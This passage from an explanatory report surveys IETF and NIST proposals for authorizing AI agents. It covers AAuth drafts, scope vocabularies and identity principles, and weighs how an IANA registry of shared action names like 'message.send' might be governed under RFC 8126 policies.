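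Hardt lets each service define its own scopes, as OAuth does. A service has to publish a description of each scope, and it should keep its existing OAuth scope names if it has any. Reusing those names makes the protocol easier to adopt, but `gmail.send` could then carry over with its meaning unchanged. Hardt also encourages each service to publish a "vocabulary" that describes its own operations, so two mail services could publish different vocabularies.

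The proposal relies on plain language to express purposes. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a June version of the same draft, describes a "mission" in which the agent states what it intends to do. The person server passes this statement and other context to the person or AI system that decides. If Maya's agent says it is "preparing the client report", her person server can take that into account when the agent asks to read a file. Another person server could interpret the same words differently.

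The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) is a proposal for customer-service agents that people reach by phone or text message. Callers can't go through an OAuth consent screen, so the agent asks for several personal details, such as a full name, a date of birth and the last digits of a social security number. The authorization server issues a token only if the details match one customer. If the model mishears or invents a date of birth, the combination will probably match nobody, so the agent is unlikely to open the wrong person's account.

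Rosenberg and White's draft helps establish whose account the agent may use, but it doesn't provide common names for what the agent may do there. Each service describes its own scopes. When an action needs human approval, the server shows the approver these descriptions and the agent's stated reason, word for word. The draft expired in April 2026 without a newer version.

Other drafts before the IETF combine existing parts of OAuth or explain where those parts are inadequate. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) combines extensions for identity across organizations, delegation from one agent to another, and evidence of consent. Chen and colleagues collected cases that would be useful evidence for anyone choosing categories, but their draft only analyzes gaps.

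NIST has concentrated on identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents. On 27 October, NIST followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out design principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. Such principles can help a bank identify the agent requesting a payment, but they don't list the actions an agent might request.

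| Effort | What it standardizes or explains | Where the names of actions come from |
|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN | The format of an authorization question and its answer | The software that uses the format |
| Hardt's AAuth | Agent identity, tokens and consent | Each service |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Tokens for agents that people reach by phone or text | Each service |
| Liu and colleagues | How to combine OAuth extensions | The draft is a framework for existing standards |
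| Chen and colleagues | Cases that OAuth handles badly | The draft is an analysis |
| NIST's tenets | Principles for managing agents' identities | The subject is identity |

It makes sense to start with formats and identity because engineers can agree on how to sign a request without settling whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it, and services would need secure messages to use a shared list of actions anyway. RFC 9396, OAuth's format for detailed permission requests, likewise leaves the contents to each service. The risk is that every service will build its own names into the new formats, and that those names will be hard to change later.

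### How a registry could work

If people agreed to share names for actions, they would need somewhere to record them. The IETF already has hundreds of registries for the names and numbers in its standards. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) maintains them, and a guide, RFC 8126, sets out the policies for adding entries. The policy chosen for a registry of agent actions would determine who could add a category and who could block one.

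| Policy | What an applicant needs | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | An unused name, a short description and contact details | Whoever registers first |
| Expert review | Approval from a designated expert | The expert |
| Specification required | The expert's approval and a stable public document defining the name | The expert, and organizations that can afford to write specifications |
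| RFC required | A document in the RFC series, which can come from outside the IETF's consensus process | The people who decide what the series publishes |
| IETF review | An RFC that has IETF consensus | People with time to take part, and anyone who benefits from delay |
| Standards action | An IETF standard or statement of best current practice | Much the same people, with a higher bar for approval |

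Suppose a registry already contains `message.send`, and a consumer group wants to add `message.send-external` so that users can treat messages to outsiders differently. Under a first come, first served policy, the group could register the name within days. IANA would check that the request was complete and the name was available, but not whether the category was good.

A mail company could also register `message.share` for the same act, and another could register `message.deliver`. If Maya blocked only the consumer group's category, her agent could still send messages through services that used the other names. Whoever registers a name usually controls later changes to its entry. RFC 8126 warns against changes that conflict with existing uses, but under this policy no expert reviews the definition.

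An expert could reject the duplicates. Hardt's proposal shows how this might work, although its registries are for technical values, such as whether an agent runs on a phone or a desktop computer. It uses the "specification required" policy, and the expert should check that a new value isn't confusingly similar to an existing one, answer within two weeks and explain any refusal.

People may disagree about whether two actions are similar. The two suppliers of Maya's contact databases disagreed about whether overwriting a phone number is destructive. If one of them applied for a separate "overwrite" category, an expert would have to decide whether it duplicated "delete", and the decision could affect how many agents ask before changing a record. The IETF's leadership appoints the experts, and applicants can appeal, but an expert may work for a company with a stake in the decision.

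IETF review would let everybody argue about the new category before it entered the registry. That would give the consumer group a fairer hearing, but also give its opponents more chances to block the category. The AI preferences group has worked by consensus for nearly two years, and its August draft had two categories. If participants couldn't agree on what "external" means for a company with contractors and subsidiaries, `message.send` would remain the only choice. Mail companies that were happy with the broad category could keep it just by prolonging the argument.

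RFC 8126 allows different policies for different parts of a registry, and IANA can let another organization assign the names within a section. The IETF could require consensus for a basic term such as "recipient" and let an insurance body manage every name that begins with `insurance.`. This would fit Madhira's division between core terms and industry vocabularies. It would also let the insurance body choose its own procedures, so an open process for the core terms wouldn't guarantee policyholders a say in how insurers define a claim.

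Services would still decide whether to use the registered names. Even if the consumer group succeeded, Google could keep `gmail.send` as a single permission for all outgoing mail. Maya's agent could then request permission to email only her colleagues, using a name every expert had approved, but Gmail would have no matching permission to grant.
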